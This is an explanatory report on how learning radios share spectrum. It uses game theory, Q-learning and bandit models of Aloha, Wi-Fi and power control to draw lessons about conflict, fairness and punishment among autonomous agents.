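# What spectrum-sharing learning radios show about conflict among autonomous AI agents

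## How radios share a band, and what counts as conflict between them

A learning radio changes its channel, power or timing based on its past results. Engineers also call it a cognitive radio when it senses its surroundings. Joseph Mitola introduced that term in print in 1999, according to *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi, 2026). When several such radios share a band, each working for its own owner, they are autonomous machines with separate goals and one limited resource. Researchers have studied this situation for about two decades, and their results offer a comparison for other AI agents that have to share a resource.

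Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals. A band is a continuous stretch of it, such as the 100 megahertz in which Elliott and colleagues place their radars, and a channel is a part of a band. A receiver tuned to a channel picks up whatever arrives on that channel, and energy from any transmitter other than the intended one is interference. A collision occurs when two or more transmissions use the same channel at the same time and some or all of them fail as a result.

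Most studies use a simplified version of this, and Zhang, Botelho and colleagues (2025) describe a typical one in *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Time is divided into slots, and in each slot a radio either stays idle or sends one packet on one of the available channels. If no other radio has picked that channel, the packet arrives and the receiver sends back a short acknowledgement. If another radio has picked it, both packets fail and no acknowledgement comes. A radio knows its own choices and their outcomes, but not how many other radios there are or what they are doing. If there are at least as many channels as radios, the radios can all transmit in every slot by using different channels, but if there are fewer, some have to wait.

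Other models define a collision differently. Elliott and colleagues divide their band into 1,024 narrow pieces and count how many two users occupy together, so a collision can be large or small. They also treat a radar's frequencies as taken between its pulses. A second radar that transmits in that gap is penalized even though the two signals never overlap in time, so the definition of a collision depends partly on a rule about who owns the frequencies.

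### Licences, incumbents and empty spectrum

Ownership is mostly a matter of law. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides who outside the federal government may transmit on which frequencies, and its *Spectrum Policy Task Force Report* (2002) describes three ways of doing so. Under "command and control", the traditional method, the regulator prescribes what each band is for. Under exclusive use, a licensee holds transferable rights to certain frequencies in a certain area. Under the commons model, any number of unlicensed users share a band, with no right to protection from interference. They must follow technical standards or etiquette rules, which are rules of access that bind every device, such as listening before transmitting.

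Some bands mix these arrangements. An incumbent is a user with prior rights whom newcomers must not disturb. In the American 3.5 gigahertz band, as Elliott and colleagues describe it, the incumbents are military radars, which come first. Carriers that bought temporary priority rights at auction come second, and the general public gets what remains. Simulations often treat the incumbent's activity as random and unaffected by the newcomers, so the newcomers compete only with one another. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Harmonic Annealing Pruning for Dynamic Spectrum Access Systems* (2025), for example, an incumbent occupies each channel with a fixed probability, regardless of what the learning radios do.

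Regulators became interested in radios that find their own frequencies because much of the licensed spectrum seemed to be unused. The FCC task force concluded that in many bands access was a bigger problem than physical scarcity. Its preliminary data showed "white spaces", portions of spectrum that nobody used for significant periods, but the task force asked for better measurements.

The armed forces had a more practical complaint, because American units abroad had to clear each system's frequencies country by country. Preston Marshall of DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that later ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, described this in *Spectrum Management Protocols in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Next Generation* (2002). According to *Shuffling the Spectrum Deck*, a SIGNAL magazine article on DARPA's neXt Generation (XG) programme, this planning took weeks or months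 before a deployment. Paul Kolodzy, who managed XG, also directed the FCC's task force.

Marshall gave a physical reason for moving the decision into the radio. At 1 megahertz, conditions are the same over a large region. At 1 gigahertz they may differ on either side of a small hill, and at 10 gigahertz they vary over tens of metres. A central planner has to allow for the worst case everywhere, while a radio can measure the conditions around it. He thought existing spectrum could hold ten times as many users.

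The XG design was much more cooperative than the learning radios that followed. Its radios were designed to tell their neighbours what they sensed, negotiate frequencies link by link, and stay within machine-readable rules that regulators could set. An independent learner learns only from its own observations and rewards, without exchanging information with other radios, which it treats as part of its surroundings.

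### How a radio learns

The simplest learner is a bandit learner, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. It repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward from the option it picked. For a radio, the options are channels, and the reward may be 1 for a packet that arrives and 0 for one that does not. The radio keeps a running average of the rewards from each channel. It usually picks the channel with the best average, but it sometimes has to try another, because early bad luck may have given a good channel a low average.

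A plain bandit learner has no notion of circumstances. Q-learning adds one. The radio keeps a table with a number, Q, for every pair of a state (what it has observed) and an action (wait, or transmit on a given channel). Q estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. After each slot the radio corrects one entry. Naparstek and Cohen (2017), in *Deep Multi-User Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Dynamic Spectrum Access*, write the correction in this form:

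new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the radio's next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the table's value for the best action available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket holds the difference between the new estimate and the table's current entry, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

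Suppose that "transmit on channel 2" and the best next action both have the value 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. If the packet arrives, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the entry rises to 5.05. If the packet collides, the new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the entry falls to 4.95. After many slots, the entries reflect how often each action has succeeded.

The table soon becomes too large. In each slot, a radio with two channels can wait, or it can succeed or collide on either channel, which makes five possible outcomes. If its state is the record of the last ten slots, there are 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) possible states, most of which the radio will never encounter. Naparstek and Cohen therefore replace the table with a deep neural network that takes the latest action and outcome and outputs an estimated Q for waiting and for each channel. Part of the network keeps a memory of earlier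 slots. Because the network generalises, it can give a usable estimate for histories the radio has never encountered.

Q-learning provably reaches the best policy, under some technical conditions, when a single agent can observe everything relevant and the rules of its environment stay fixed. With a second learner, those rules no longer stay fixed from either agent's point of view. Suppose radio A has learned that channel 1 nearly always works, because radio B has been using channel 2. If B then tries channel 1, A's estimate is out of date, and when A reacts, B's estimates go out of date too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected reward can change even if it keeps its own policy fixed, because the others keep updating theirs. The single-agent guarantee of convergence then no longer applies.

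Naparstek and Cohen note that Q-learning has often done well with several agents even without the guarantee, but designers still have to work around the problem. Single-agent systems commonly store old experiences and train on them again. Naparstek and Cohen dropped this practice because interactions among the users make it undesirable. Zhang and colleagues have each radio learn more slowly from disappointing results when its predictions fit badly, since a bad fit may mean that the other radios are still experimenting.

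### Transmit or wait

Game theory sets the learning aside and asks where self-interested radios could come to rest. Felegyhazi and Hubaux (2006), in *Game Theory in Wireless Networks*, use a small game with two radios and one channel. Each radio either transmits or waits, without knowing what the other will do. A packet that gets through is worth 1, and every attempt costs a small amount of energy. With that cost set at 0.1, the payoffs are as follows, radio A's first:

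| | B waits | B transmits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 0.9 |
| **A transmits** | 0.9, 0 | −0.1, −0.1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. It is an equilibrium for A to transmit while B waits, because A would lose by stopping and B would cause a collision by starting. The reverse, with B transmitting and A waiting, is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, both radios choose at random. If B transmits with probability y, A earns 0.9 − y on average by transmitting and 0 by waiting. These are equal at y = 0.9, so A has no reason to prefer either. The same is true for B, so when both transmit 90 per cent of the time, neither can do better by changing alone. They then collide in 81 slots out of 100, and each earns nothing on average.

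An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The two equilibria with one transmitter are Pareto-efficient, since the waiting radio could gain only at the other's expense, but the random equilibrium is not. All three are selfish equilibria, meaning Nash equilibria of agents that each maximise their own reward, so selfishness alone does not determine how well the channel works.

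The price of anarchy measures the possible damage by dividing the best possible total welfare by the total welfare at the worst equilibrium. The best total here is 0.9. If the radios are not allowed to randomise, every equilibrium also yields 0.9, so the price of anarchy is 1 and no welfare is lost. If they are allowed to randomise, the worst equilibrium yields 0 and the price of anarchy is infinite. The price of anarchy therefore means little unless the reader knows which strategies the modeller allowed.

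Over many slots, the radios could take turns and earn an average of 0.45 each per slot. Radio A might still try to take B's turns. It would lose 0.1 in each collision, but if B learned to give way, A would end up with 0.9 in every slot. B can rule this out with grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone deviates and then punishes permanently. B would take turns until A first transmitted out of turn, then transmit in every slot. After that, A could earn at most 0, by always waiting.

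Felegyhazi and Hubaux work out the strategy for a different game, in which two radios relay each other's packets and each can save a little energy by dropping the other's. Refusing once saves that energy once but loses all later cooperation, so it leaves a radio worse off if the two are likely enough to meet again. Their analysis assumes that every player sees every past move. A radio that receives only acknowledgements learns that a collision happened, but with three or more radios in the band it cannot tell which one to punish.

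### Four kinds of failure

Radios are in conflict when they try to use a resource in ways that cannot all succeed. This doesn't require hostility. A selfish radio breaks the common protocol for its own gain, and the harm to others is a by-product. Only a jammer, which breaks the protocol to harm others even when doing so leaves it worse off, comes close to an enemy in the ordinary sense.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that is not Pareto-efficient among agents whose interests partly clash, and it includes the depletion of a common resource. This covers overuse, in which radios transmit so often that the band carries less than it could, and they would all gain if they all transmitted less. The random equilibrium in the table is an example.

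If A transmits in every slot and B never does, the channel is fully busy and the outcome is Pareto-efficient, but B gets nothing. Measures of total traffic don't detect this inequality, so engineers also measure fairness. A common measure is Jain's index, which equals 1 when all shares are equal and falls to 1/n when one of n radios takes everything. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, radios trained with their method scored 48.1 per cent higher on this index, on average, than radios trained with a common baseline. The radios learned their transmission patterns, but the researchers had built fairness into the reward by making it smaller for a successful transmission on a band the radio had just been using.

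Radios can oscillate between channels even when there are enough for everyone. For example, two radios collide on channel 1, both move to channel 2, collide again and both move back. One channel each would meet both radios' needs, but they never settle because each keeps reacting to the other's last choice. Their interests hardly conflict, so the case is close to what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, a failure among agents that share a goal.

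Hammond and colleagues treat collusion separately from conflict because colluding agents coordinate successfully, but in a way that harms someone else. They add that it may be hard to speak of intent with simple learning systems. Two sellers of spectrum access that both keep their prices high are an example of collusion, whether they agreed to do so or their pricing software merely learned that it was profitable. The remedies can also be opposite, since exchanging messages would help two radios stop oscillating but could help two sellers keep their prices high.

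## Radios that transmit more and more often on a crowded channel

Slotted Aloha is one of the simplest ways to share a channel. A radio with a packet to send transmits in each time slot with some probability, without listening first, and tries again later if the packet collides with another. Almost every cellular network used it for phones' requests to connect, according to MacKenzie and Wicker's *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information* (2003).

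Suppose ten radios share one channel and always have packets waiting. A radio delivers a packet when it transmits and the other nine stay silent. If each radio transmits with probability 0.1 in each time slot, it delivers a packet with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039, so the ten radios together deliver about 0.39 packets per slot. When n radios all use the same probability, the total is highest at 1/n, and this maximum falls towards 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows.

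If one of the ten radios starts to transmit in every slot, its packet gets through whenever the other nine are silent, which has probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The other nine get nothing through because their packets always collide with its own. If a second radio also transmits in every slot, those two collide every time and no packets get through.

Radios could reach this point in small steps. If nine of them keep transmitting with probability 0.1, total throughput stays at 0.39 whatever the tenth does. By moving from 0.1 to 0.2, the tenth doubles its own throughput, and each of the others loses about 11 per cent. The total falls when the others follow. It is 0.27 if all ten transmit with probability 0.2, 0.12 at 0.3, and 0.01 at 0.5. Even then, a radio that raises its probability alone gains, because its throughput is its own probability multiplied by the chance that all the others are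 silent, which it cannot influence.

The radios therefore cannot be at a Nash equilibrium if all of them sometimes wait. *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (2012) shows that a set of transmission probabilities is an equilibrium if and only if at least one user transmits with probability 1. The equilibria range from a fully used channel, with one radio transmitting and nine silent, to a channel that carries nothing, so the price of anarchy is infinite. *Stochastic Loss Aversion for Random Medium Access* (2012) describes the case where every user always transmits as a stable deadlock.

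### When each attempt has a cost

These results assume that a failed transmission does not reduce a user's payoff. MacKenzie and Wicker subtract an amount c, between 0 and 1, for every attempt and make a delivered packet worth 1. The value of c depends on such things as battery power, so a designer cannot simply set it. A user contends for the channel from the time it has a packet until the packet gets through. In each slot it knows how many users are contending, and its strategy is a transmission probability for each possible number. MacKenzie and Wicker prove that there is always a strategy that is a best response when everyone else uses it too.

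When the model has many users, each can expect to wait so long that its future prospects are worth almost nothing, and only the current slot matters. Transmitting and waiting are then equally good when the chance that everybody else is silent equals c, the cost of transmitting. The same condition made the radios in the earlier two-radio game transmit 90 per cent of the time, because the cost there was 0.1. If n users each transmit with probability γ/n, the chance of silence is about e^(−γ), so γ = −ln c. The channel then delivers γe^(−γ) = −c ln c packets per slot. If new packets arrive more slowly than this, the backlog does not grow without limit.

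The formula gives only 0.05 packets per slot at a cost of 0.01, and 0.23 at a cost of 0.1. It peaks at 0.37 when the cost c is 1/e. At that cost, the channel carries as much traffic with selfish users as it would if they all followed the best algorithm a designer could prescribe. At higher costs, selfish users transmit too rarely, and the channel carries only 0.09 packets per slot at a cost of 0.9.

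The collapse at low cost also depends on collisions destroying every packet. Some receivers can pick out the strongest of several signals. If a receiver could always do so, throughput would rise towards one packet per slot as the cost approached zero, because one packet would still get through when everyone transmitted. MacKenzie and Wicker caution that their results need not hold, even as bounds, for users who do not know how many others are contending.

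### Wi-Fi stations that shorten their wait

Wi-Fi stations listen before they transmit. When the channel is free, a station waits for a random number of very short time slots, drawn from a range called the contention window. After each collision it doubles the window. The station's own software controls this wait, so an owner can change it. *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks* (Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues, 2005) analysed stations that keep their window at a low value W, even after collisions.

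Such a cheater transmits in any given slot with probability 2/(W + 1). This is about 6 per cent with a window of 30 and 18 per cent with a window of 10, and with a window of 1 the station never waits. Čagalj and colleagues show that a cheater's throughput rises as its window shrinks, unless another cheater already has a window of 1. If the cheaters play the game only once, every equilibrium therefore has at least one station with a window of 1. If there is exactly one, it takes the whole channel. If there are more, no station gets any throughput, and the researchers consider this more likely because every cheater tries to get as much capacity as possible.

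The cheaters would all do better if they all used the same, larger window. In simulations with 20 stations, ten of them cheaters, the best common window was 30. This outcome is Pareto-efficient among the cheaters, but it is not an equilibrium of the one-off game because each cheater could gain by lowering its own window. Čagalj and colleagues make it stable in a repeated game by adding detection and punishment.

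Each cheater measures every station's throughput for a set time, such as 20 seconds. If another station has received more than it has, by more than a tolerance of, say, 5 per cent, it jams that station's packets. The jamming lasts just long enough to make the two stations' average throughputs equal:

jamming time = (the other's throughput ÷ own throughput − 1) × observation time

A station that got three times as much over 20 seconds loses its packets for the next 40. Unlike grim trigger, this punishment is proportionate and ends. It is possible because all the stations hear one another and each has an identifier it cannot fake.

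Jamming alone equalises throughput at a low level, because the aggressive stations keep causing collisions. The researchers therefore also programmed each cheater to enlarge its window by 5 whenever it found itself jammed for 5 seconds. In one simulation, three cheaters began with windows of 5, 10 and 15, while seven others used 30 and ten stations followed the Wi-Fi standard. Čagalj and colleagues report these throughputs per station, in bytes per second:

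| Station | Jamming only | Jamming and larger windows |
|---|---|---|
| Cheater starting at 5 | 2,843 | 10,356 |
| Cheater starting at 10 | 2,686 | 10,185 |
| Cheater starting at 15 | 2,565 | 10,239 |
| Each of the other cheaters | 2,544 | 10,172 |
| Each station following the standard | 270 | 1,981 |

All three aggressive cheaters ended up at a window of 30, and throughput among the cheaters roughly quadrupled. Stations that obeyed the standard also gained, but they still received only about a fifth as much throughput as a cheater. The scheme restores efficiency among the cheaters but still rewards cheating, and the researchers expect that every station would eventually cheat.

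The cheaters can find the best window by trial and error. One of them enlarges its window a little and jams the others until they follow, and each then checks whether its throughput has improved. In a simulation with seven cheaters, the group raised its window from 5 to 20 this way and stopped there, at the best value. The search rule, the detection and the punishment were all programmed.

Detection by throughput is sometimes wrong because Wi-Fi is uneven over short periods, even among honest stations. In one test, a station got 6 per cent more throughput than another with the same window. The method also fails if stations have different amounts to send or cannot all hear one another. For those cases, Čagalj and colleagues recommend comparing average waiting times, as Raya, Hubaux and Aad do in *DOMINO* (2004), a system for detecting greedy stations at public Wi-Fi hotspots. *Pricing and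 Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* instead considers having the network operator charge users according to how often they transmit, or install a device that reduces the throughput of those who transmit too much.

### Deep Q-learning with more users than channels

Čagalj's stations followed rules that people had written. Naparstek and Cohen study radios that learn how often to transmit. They use the usual slotted model with acknowledgements, in which N users share K channels and always have packets to send. Under the individual reward, a user earns 1 for each of its own packets that arrives, and 0 whether it collides or waits.

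If there are at least as many channels as users, it is an equilibrium for each user to transmit permanently on its own channel, and no capacity goes to waste. The theorem also shows that when there are more users than channels, it is an equilibrium for all users to transmit in every slot, provided every channel has at least one user. Suppose radio A is on channel 1 and radios B and C are both on channel 2. A always succeeds, while B and C always collide. B would gain nothing by waiting or by moving to channel 1, where it would collide with A, and the same is true of C. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no radio has a reason to deviate from it, whatever happened earlier.

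An equilibrium can exist without learners ever reaching it. Naparstek and Cohen argue that learners would reach this one, because if users adjust their transmission probabilities one after another, each to increase its own success rate, the probabilities will rise towards 1. The reasoning is the same as for the ten Aloha radios. This argument about incentives does not prove that Q-learning would produce the same result, and their experiments cannot confirm it because they include no separately trained radios.

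Their remedy is common training, in which the learning algorithm estimates the value of each action assuming that all users follow the same policy. In the ten-radio example, if nine radios keep transmitting with probability 0.1 per slot, the tenth can raise its chance of delivering a packet in a slot from 0.039 to 0.35 by moving from 0.1 to 0.9. If all ten move to 0.9, each delivers less than one packet in a billion slots. Common training compares only the cases in which all ten radios use the same probability, so it favours 0.1 over 0.9.

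Naparstek and Cohen prove a limited version of this. For a fixed number of channels, the probability that common training ends in the permanent-transmission equilibrium approaches zero as the number of users grows. The proof treats permanent transmission as transmitting with a probability just below 1, because otherwise every reward on a crowded channel would be exactly zero. The result makes one bad outcome unlikely for large groups but does not establish where training will end, so the evidence that it ends well comes from simulation.

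The main comparison used separate simulated groups of 3 to 11 users, each group sharing a channel. For groups of this size, Aloha with the best transmission probability delivers packets in about 39 to 45 per cent of slots. The trained radios achieved almost 80 per cent, although only the Aloha radios were set up using the number of users in their group. However, the trained radios had the advantage of a memory of earlier slots, which they can use to learn to keep out of the way of others. An Aloha radio's decision does not depend on earlier slots.

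A different measure, also about 80 per cent, is the share of simulation runs in which the radios settled on Pareto-efficient sharing, with no collisions and no idle slots.

### Individual and system-wide rewards

Naparstek and Cohen trained their network with three rewards. Throughput was almost the same under all three, but its distribution among users differed. With the individual reward, users got unequal shares, though every user got some. Which user did best depended on the starting conditions and on chance.

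Every user then received the same reward, the total number of packets that all of them delivered. The radios often settled on a pattern in which some users transmitted all the time and the rest never did. The total doesn't depend on who sends the packets, and keeping a fixed set of transmitters is a simple way to avoid collisions.

The remaining reward was also system-wide, but it used the sum of the logarithms of the users' throughputs. In training, a user's first delivered packet added 1 to the common reward, its second added 1/2 and its tenth added 1/10, so another packet was worth most when it came from a user that had delivered few. The radios often learned to divide the channels almost equally, without collisions or idle slots.

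*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025) reports a similar effect in Wi-Fi. The researchers trained several access points, the devices that connect users to a network, with a shared reward that partly accounted for fairness. The system still converged on maximum throughput by sacrificing the access point with the worst interference, because all the access points received a reward even when that one failed. When the researchers added individual rewards, that access point regained some transmission opportunities, but total throughput fell.

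In Naparstek and Cohen's system, the radios acted separately but were not independent learners. A central computer trained one network for all users before they began to operate, and each radio downloaded a copy. In use, each radio made decisions from its own acknowledgements, without exchanging messages. The designers ensured that the assumption behind common training was true. Their proposition does not cover a radio whose owner trains it separately to do well against the others' downloaded policy.

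### A learning radio among simpler ones

New radios often have to share a channel with older ones that do not learn. In *Deep-Reinforcement Learning Multiple Access for Heterogeneous Wireless Networks*, Yu, Wang and Liew (2017) put a deep Q-learning radio on a channel with some radios that had fixed slots in a repeating ten-slot frame and others that used Aloha. The learner did not know which protocols the others followed. It received an acknowledgement when it transmitted and listened when it waited, so it observed more than Naparstek and Cohen's users did. Its reward was 1 whenever any radio's packet got through.

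When the learner shared the channel with a single fixed-slot radio, it found the unused slots and brought the total close to one packet per slot. It reached 80 per cent of that total in fewer than 5,000 slots, or about five seconds if a slot lasts a millisecond. The researchers then added an Aloha radio that transmitted in a tenth of all slots, which lowered the best possible total to 0.9, and the learner came close to that too.

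That total is a poor measure of how well the radios coexist. To reach 0.9, the learner has to transmit in every slot that the fixed-slot radio leaves free, so the Aloha radio collides each time it transmits and delivers nothing. The reward favors this because a free slot succeeds nine times out of ten if the learner fills it, but only once in ten if it is left to the Aloha radio.

Using several learners did not correct the problem. Yu and colleagues simulated three learners with one fixed-slot radio and two Aloha radios, and total throughput was again close to the best possible. But without coordination among the learners, one of them could take every slot that the fixed-slot radio did not use. The other two learners and both Aloha radios then got nothing, even though all three learners had total throughput as their goal.

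To make the shares fairer, the researchers changed the objective to the sum of the logarithms of the radios' throughputs. They also had a central gateway train the three learners as one large agent and give them turns to transmit. In simulation, each radio's throughput then came close to its fair optimum. As with common training, the improvement depended on someone having authority over all the learning radios.

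### Learners with no central training

Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?*, tested truly independent learners. In their simulation, 5 to 20 or more stations shared one channel, and each was a bandit learner that could either transmit or wait. The stations had no prior training, exchanged no messages and did not know how many others there were. A successful transmission earned a reward of 1, waiting earned 0 and a collision earned −1.

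The outcome depended on the learning algorithm. Stations using Softmax, which turns the estimated value of each option into a probability of choosing it, converged on nearly identical transmission probabilities. In large groups, their total throughput was close to the 0.37 limit for fair random access, with a fairness index above 0.93. Stations using EXP3, an algorithm designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily, behaved much the same way.

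With Thompson sampling, one or a few stations came to dominate the channel. A station using this method draws a random guess at the value of each option, based on its experience so far, and takes the option with the highest guess. In one version, a single station ended up transmitting almost all the time while the rest hardly ever did, and the channel delivered nearly one packet per slot. In another version, a few stations became dominant, and in larger groups they collided so often that total throughput fell below that of Softmax.

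None of these groups reached the deadlock in Naparstek and Cohen's argument, where everybody transmits, probably because their reward was different. A penalty of 1 for each collision corresponds to a cost of 0.5 in MacKenzie and Wicker's model, and their formula then gives 0.35 packets per slot, close to the maximum of 0.37. The penalty had therefore already removed most of the incentive to crowd the channel. Szczech and colleagues had also tuned the algorithms' settings for both throughput and fairness, and all stations in a group used the same algorithm and settings. Owners who chose settings to benefit their own stations might get a different result.

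The same experiments included an older method, ALOHA-Q, in which stations use Q-learning to find slots in a repeating cycle. With 20 slots and 20 stations, the channel worked at full efficiency. With any other number of stations throughput dropped, so the method did well only when the designer had correctly guessed how many stations there would be.

Another option is to let radios learn without giving them control over how aggressively they compete. In the model in *Evolutionary Game and Learning for Dynamic Spectrum Access* (Chen and Huang, 2011), each radio learns only which channel to use. Radios that pick the same free channel start random timers, all drawn from the same range, and the radio whose timer runs out first transmits. If k radios compete, each can expect 1/k of the channel's capacity, so the total doesn't depend on k. Chen and Huang prove that radios learning independently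 converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but they assume that no radio shortens its timer the way the cheating Wi-Fi stations did.

Learners have more control in *Decentralized Spatial Reuse Optimization in Wi-Fi* (2026), where each network chooses its own transmit power and how strong another signal must be before it treats the channel as busy. According to the paper, if such networks each maximise their own throughput, standard learning methods typically lead to Nash equilibria, which are often inefficient when the networks interfere with one another.

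## Two networks that choose their transmit power

In the slotted models, a transmission either arrives or fails. In practice, when a weaker signal is using the same frequencies, a receiver can often still pick out its own transmitter's signal, but at a lower data rate. Networks can then compete by choosing how much power to put on each frequency.

Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, analysed this contest as the Gaussian interference game. Each player is a network consisting of one transmitter and one receiver. It has a fixed amount of power, which it can distribute over the band as it likes, and it wants the highest data rate. Shannon's formula gives that rate in bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth:

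rate = log₂(1 + signal ÷ (noise + interference))

If the power varies across the band, the network's rate is the average of this expression over all frequencies. Because of the logarithm, doubling an already strong signal adds only about one bit, while doubling the clean bandwidth nearly doubles the rate. A network therefore has a reason to use as much of the band as it can.

The formula assumes that receivers treat other networks' signals as noise. Leshem and Zehavi (2009), in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*, point out that very strong interference need not reduce capacity, since a receiver can decode the interfering signal and subtract it. Etkin and colleagues leave out this technique because it requires complex receivers and accurate knowledge of the channel.

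### Water-filling

A network's best reply to a given pattern of interference is called water-filling. The network puts the most power into the frequencies where noise plus interference is lowest, and none into those where it is highest. The name comes from picturing power as water poured into a vessel whose floor height at each frequency is the noise plus interference there.

In iterative water-filling, each network measures the noise and interference at its own receiver, water-fills over them, and repeats this after the others have adjusted. The networks exchange no messages. The rule is programmed and depends only on current measurements.

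Suppose two networks, A and B, have equal power. If either spreads its power evenly, its signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. Each receiver picks up the other network's signal at half the strength of its own, which is a cross-gain of 0.5. The networks begin with half the band each, so each has a power level of 200 in its own half, with the noise level set at 1. A now finds a floor of 1 in its own half and 101 in B's half. It moves a quarter of its power into B's half, which brings the surface to 151 everywhere. B then adjusts to A, and so on:

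| | A's power in A's half, B's half | B's power in A's half, B's half |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200, 0 | 0, 200 |
| A adjusts | 150, 50 | 0, 200 |
| B adjusts | 150, 50 | 75, 125 |
| A adjusts | 112.5, 87.5 | 75, 125 |
| B adjusts | 112.5, 87.5 | 93.75, 106.25 |

The difference between the two halves shrinks by half at each step because the cross-gain is 0.5, so both networks end up spreading their power evenly. Etkin and colleagues prove a general version for channels that treat all frequencies alike. If the cross-gains at each receiver add up to less than the gain from its own transmitter, spreading power evenly is the only Nash equilibrium, and each round of water-filling brings the networks closer to it. For channels that vary with frequency, *Asynchronous Iterative Waterfilling for Gaussian Frequency-Selective Interference Channels* (Scutari, 2008) gives conditions under which the networks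 reach a unique equilibrium even if some adjust more often than others or use outdated measurements.

Strong interference can have the opposite effect. If both cross-gains in the example were above 1, each adjustment would enlarge any small difference between the halves. Etkin and colleagues show that the networks then settle on uneven allocations that give both higher rates than spreading would. Taking half the band each is also an equilibrium in this case, because neither network gains by moving power into a half where the other's signal is so strong.

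With three networks, water-filling may never settle. In one of Leshem and Zehavi's examples, three networks share two channels, and every receiver picks up all transmitters equally strongly. Channel 2 is noisier than channel 1 by the full power of one network. All three networks start on channel 1, move together to channel 2 because channel 1 is crowded, and then move back because channel 2 has become crowded too. Two networks on channel 1 and one on channel 2 would be an equilibrium, but the networks never reach it if they all adjust at the same time.

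Networks that adjust one at a time do not always settle. Leshem and Zehavi place three networks in a ring, where each receiver hears one neighbour twice as strongly as its own transmitter. A takes channel 1, so B, which hears A, takes channel 2. C hears B and takes channel 1, so A, which hears C, moves to channel 2, and the switching continues around the ring. This game has a single equilibrium, in which every network puts two thirds of its power on channel 1, but neither simultaneous nor one-at-a-time adjustment reaches it.

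### Splitting the band or spreading over it

The two networks in the first example do settle, but on a poor outcome in which both spread their power across the whole band. Each then gets log₂(1 + 100/51), or 1.57 bits per second per hertz. If they kept to separate halves of the band, each would get ½ log₂(1 + 200), or 3.83.

Splitting is not an equilibrium, however. If A alone water-fills, it gets ½ log₂(1 + 150) + ½ log₂(1 + 50/101), or 3.91. B, which now faces interference of 25 in its own half, gets ½ log₂(1 + 200/26), or 1.56. The rates are as follows, A's first:

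| | B keeps to its half | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its half** | 3.83, 3.83 | 1.56, 3.91 |
| **A competes** | 3.91, 1.56 | 1.57, 1.57 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each network does better by competing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither competed. If A deviates from the split, it gains 2 per cent and B loses 59 per cent.

The type of game depends on the cross-gain. Leshem and Zehavi distinguish three ranges, and with the power used here the boundaries lie at about 0.07 and 0.50. Below 0.07 there is no dilemma, because the networks interfere so little that both do best by spreading. Between the boundaries they face the prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.50 the game resembles "chicken", in which a network whose rival spreads does better to keep to its own half. The chicken result holds only if the networks must choose between spreading and keeping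 to their own halves. If they can distribute their power freely, spreading remains the only equilibrium for any cross-gain below 1, by the theorem of Etkin and colleagues.

More power does not help the networks when both spread, because it strengthens the interference as much as the signal. With a hundred times the power, each network would get 7.14 by splitting but only 1.58 by spreading. Etkin and colleagues conclude that the loss from selfish play can be arbitrarily large. *Spectrum Sharing between Wireless Networks* (Grokop and Tse, 2008) puts the price of anarchy at about 5 for two links with a cross-gain of 1 and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise.

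### How the threat of punishment supports a split

Networks in neighbouring flats may share a band for years. Etkin and colleagues therefore model an endlessly repeated game in which every network observes what happened in each round. They prove that networks that are patient enough can sustain any feasible set of rates that gives each network more than it would get if all of them spread their power across the band.

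The proof uses a grim trigger strategy, in which any deviation from the agreed frequencies makes all networks permanently spread their power over the whole band. The threat is credible because spreading is an equilibrium of the single round, so no network can gain by refusing to carry it out.

How patient the networks must be follows from three of the rates in the table. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight of the next round relative to the current one. A network that always complies gets 3.83 in every round. A network that deviates gets 3.91 once and 1.57 from then on. Complying is at least as good if

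3.83 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 3.91 + δ × 1.57 ÷ (1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (3.91 − 3.83) ÷ (3.91 − 1.57)

With unrounded rates, the threshold is 0.036, so even a network that gives the next round 4 per cent of the weight of the current one would comply. Not complying would risk more than half its rate for a gain of 2 per cent.

The punishment can also be temporary. If the networks spread for one round after a deviation and then return to the split, the deviator gains 0.08 now and loses 2.26 in the next round. The threshold rises only to 0.037.

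### What punishment requires

These thresholds assume that the other network notices a deviation after one round. If it takes k rounds, the deviator collects 3.91 in each of them, and grim trigger deters deviation only if δᵏ is at least 0.036. This raises the threshold for δ to 0.72 for a delay of ten rounds and to 0.97 for a delay of a hundred.

A deviation is hard to hide, at least in this example. If A moves 5 per cent of its power into B's half, A's rate rises by less than 1 per cent, but B's falls by a third. B still has to rule out other causes of the drop, such as an obstacle that weakens its own signal.

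B knows who deviated when there are only two networks, but a victim may be unable to tell when there are more. Grim trigger avoids this problem by making every network spread its power, which harms the networks that complied as well as the deviator. The cheating Wi-Fi stations that Čagalj and colleagues studied could jam a single offender only because every station had an identifier it could not fake.

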